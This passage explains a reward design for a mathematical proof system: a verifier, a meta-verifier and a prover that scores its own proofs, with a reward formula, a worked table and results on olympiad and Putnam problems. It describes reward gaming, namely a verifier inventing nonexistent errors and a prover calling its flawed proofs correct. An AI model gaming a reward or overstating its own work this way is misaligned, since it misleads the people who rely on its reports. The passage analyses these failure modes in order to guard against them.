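A verifier can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the errors it describes don't exist. The researchers therefore had experts rate the verifier's written analyses, and trained a *meta-verifier* on those ratings. Adding the meta-verifier's score to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its proof scores less accurate. However, the meta-verifier also measured that improvement, so some of it may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier scores highly.

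The model that writes the proofs, called the prover, also had to assess its own work. Before training for this, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues then rewarded it for both the proof and the assessment:

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the prover gives its own proof, and m is a score for the quality of the prover's written assessment. A reply in the wrong format earns nothing. If m is 1, the rewards are:

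| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A prover gets a higher reward for recognising a failed proof than for calling it correct, but a correct proof always gets a higher reward than a failed one. As long as the verifier is accurate, the prover can't get the maximum reward by calling every proof correct.

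The trained model could write a proof, assess it and revise it until it found no more faults. For the hardest contest problems, it started with 64 proofs, produced 64 assessments of each, and repeatedly revised the best ones. Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90. When it failed to solve a problem completely, it usually identified real faults in its proof. Shao and colleagues don't report a comparison without the reward for self-assessment, so how much that reward contributed to these results is unknown.

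The verifier was also less separate from the prover than the formula suggests. In each round, the prover started as a copy of the verifier, and from the second round on, the verifier started from a model that could both write and check proofs, so errors could pass between them. In the last two rounds, the system also labelled new proofs without human labellers. It analysed each proof many times and gave it a low score only if further checks confirmed enough of the faults it had reported. If it confirmed no faults, it labelled the proof correct, so a faulty proof would enter the training data as a good one if every check missed the fault. The researchers report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they give no figures.
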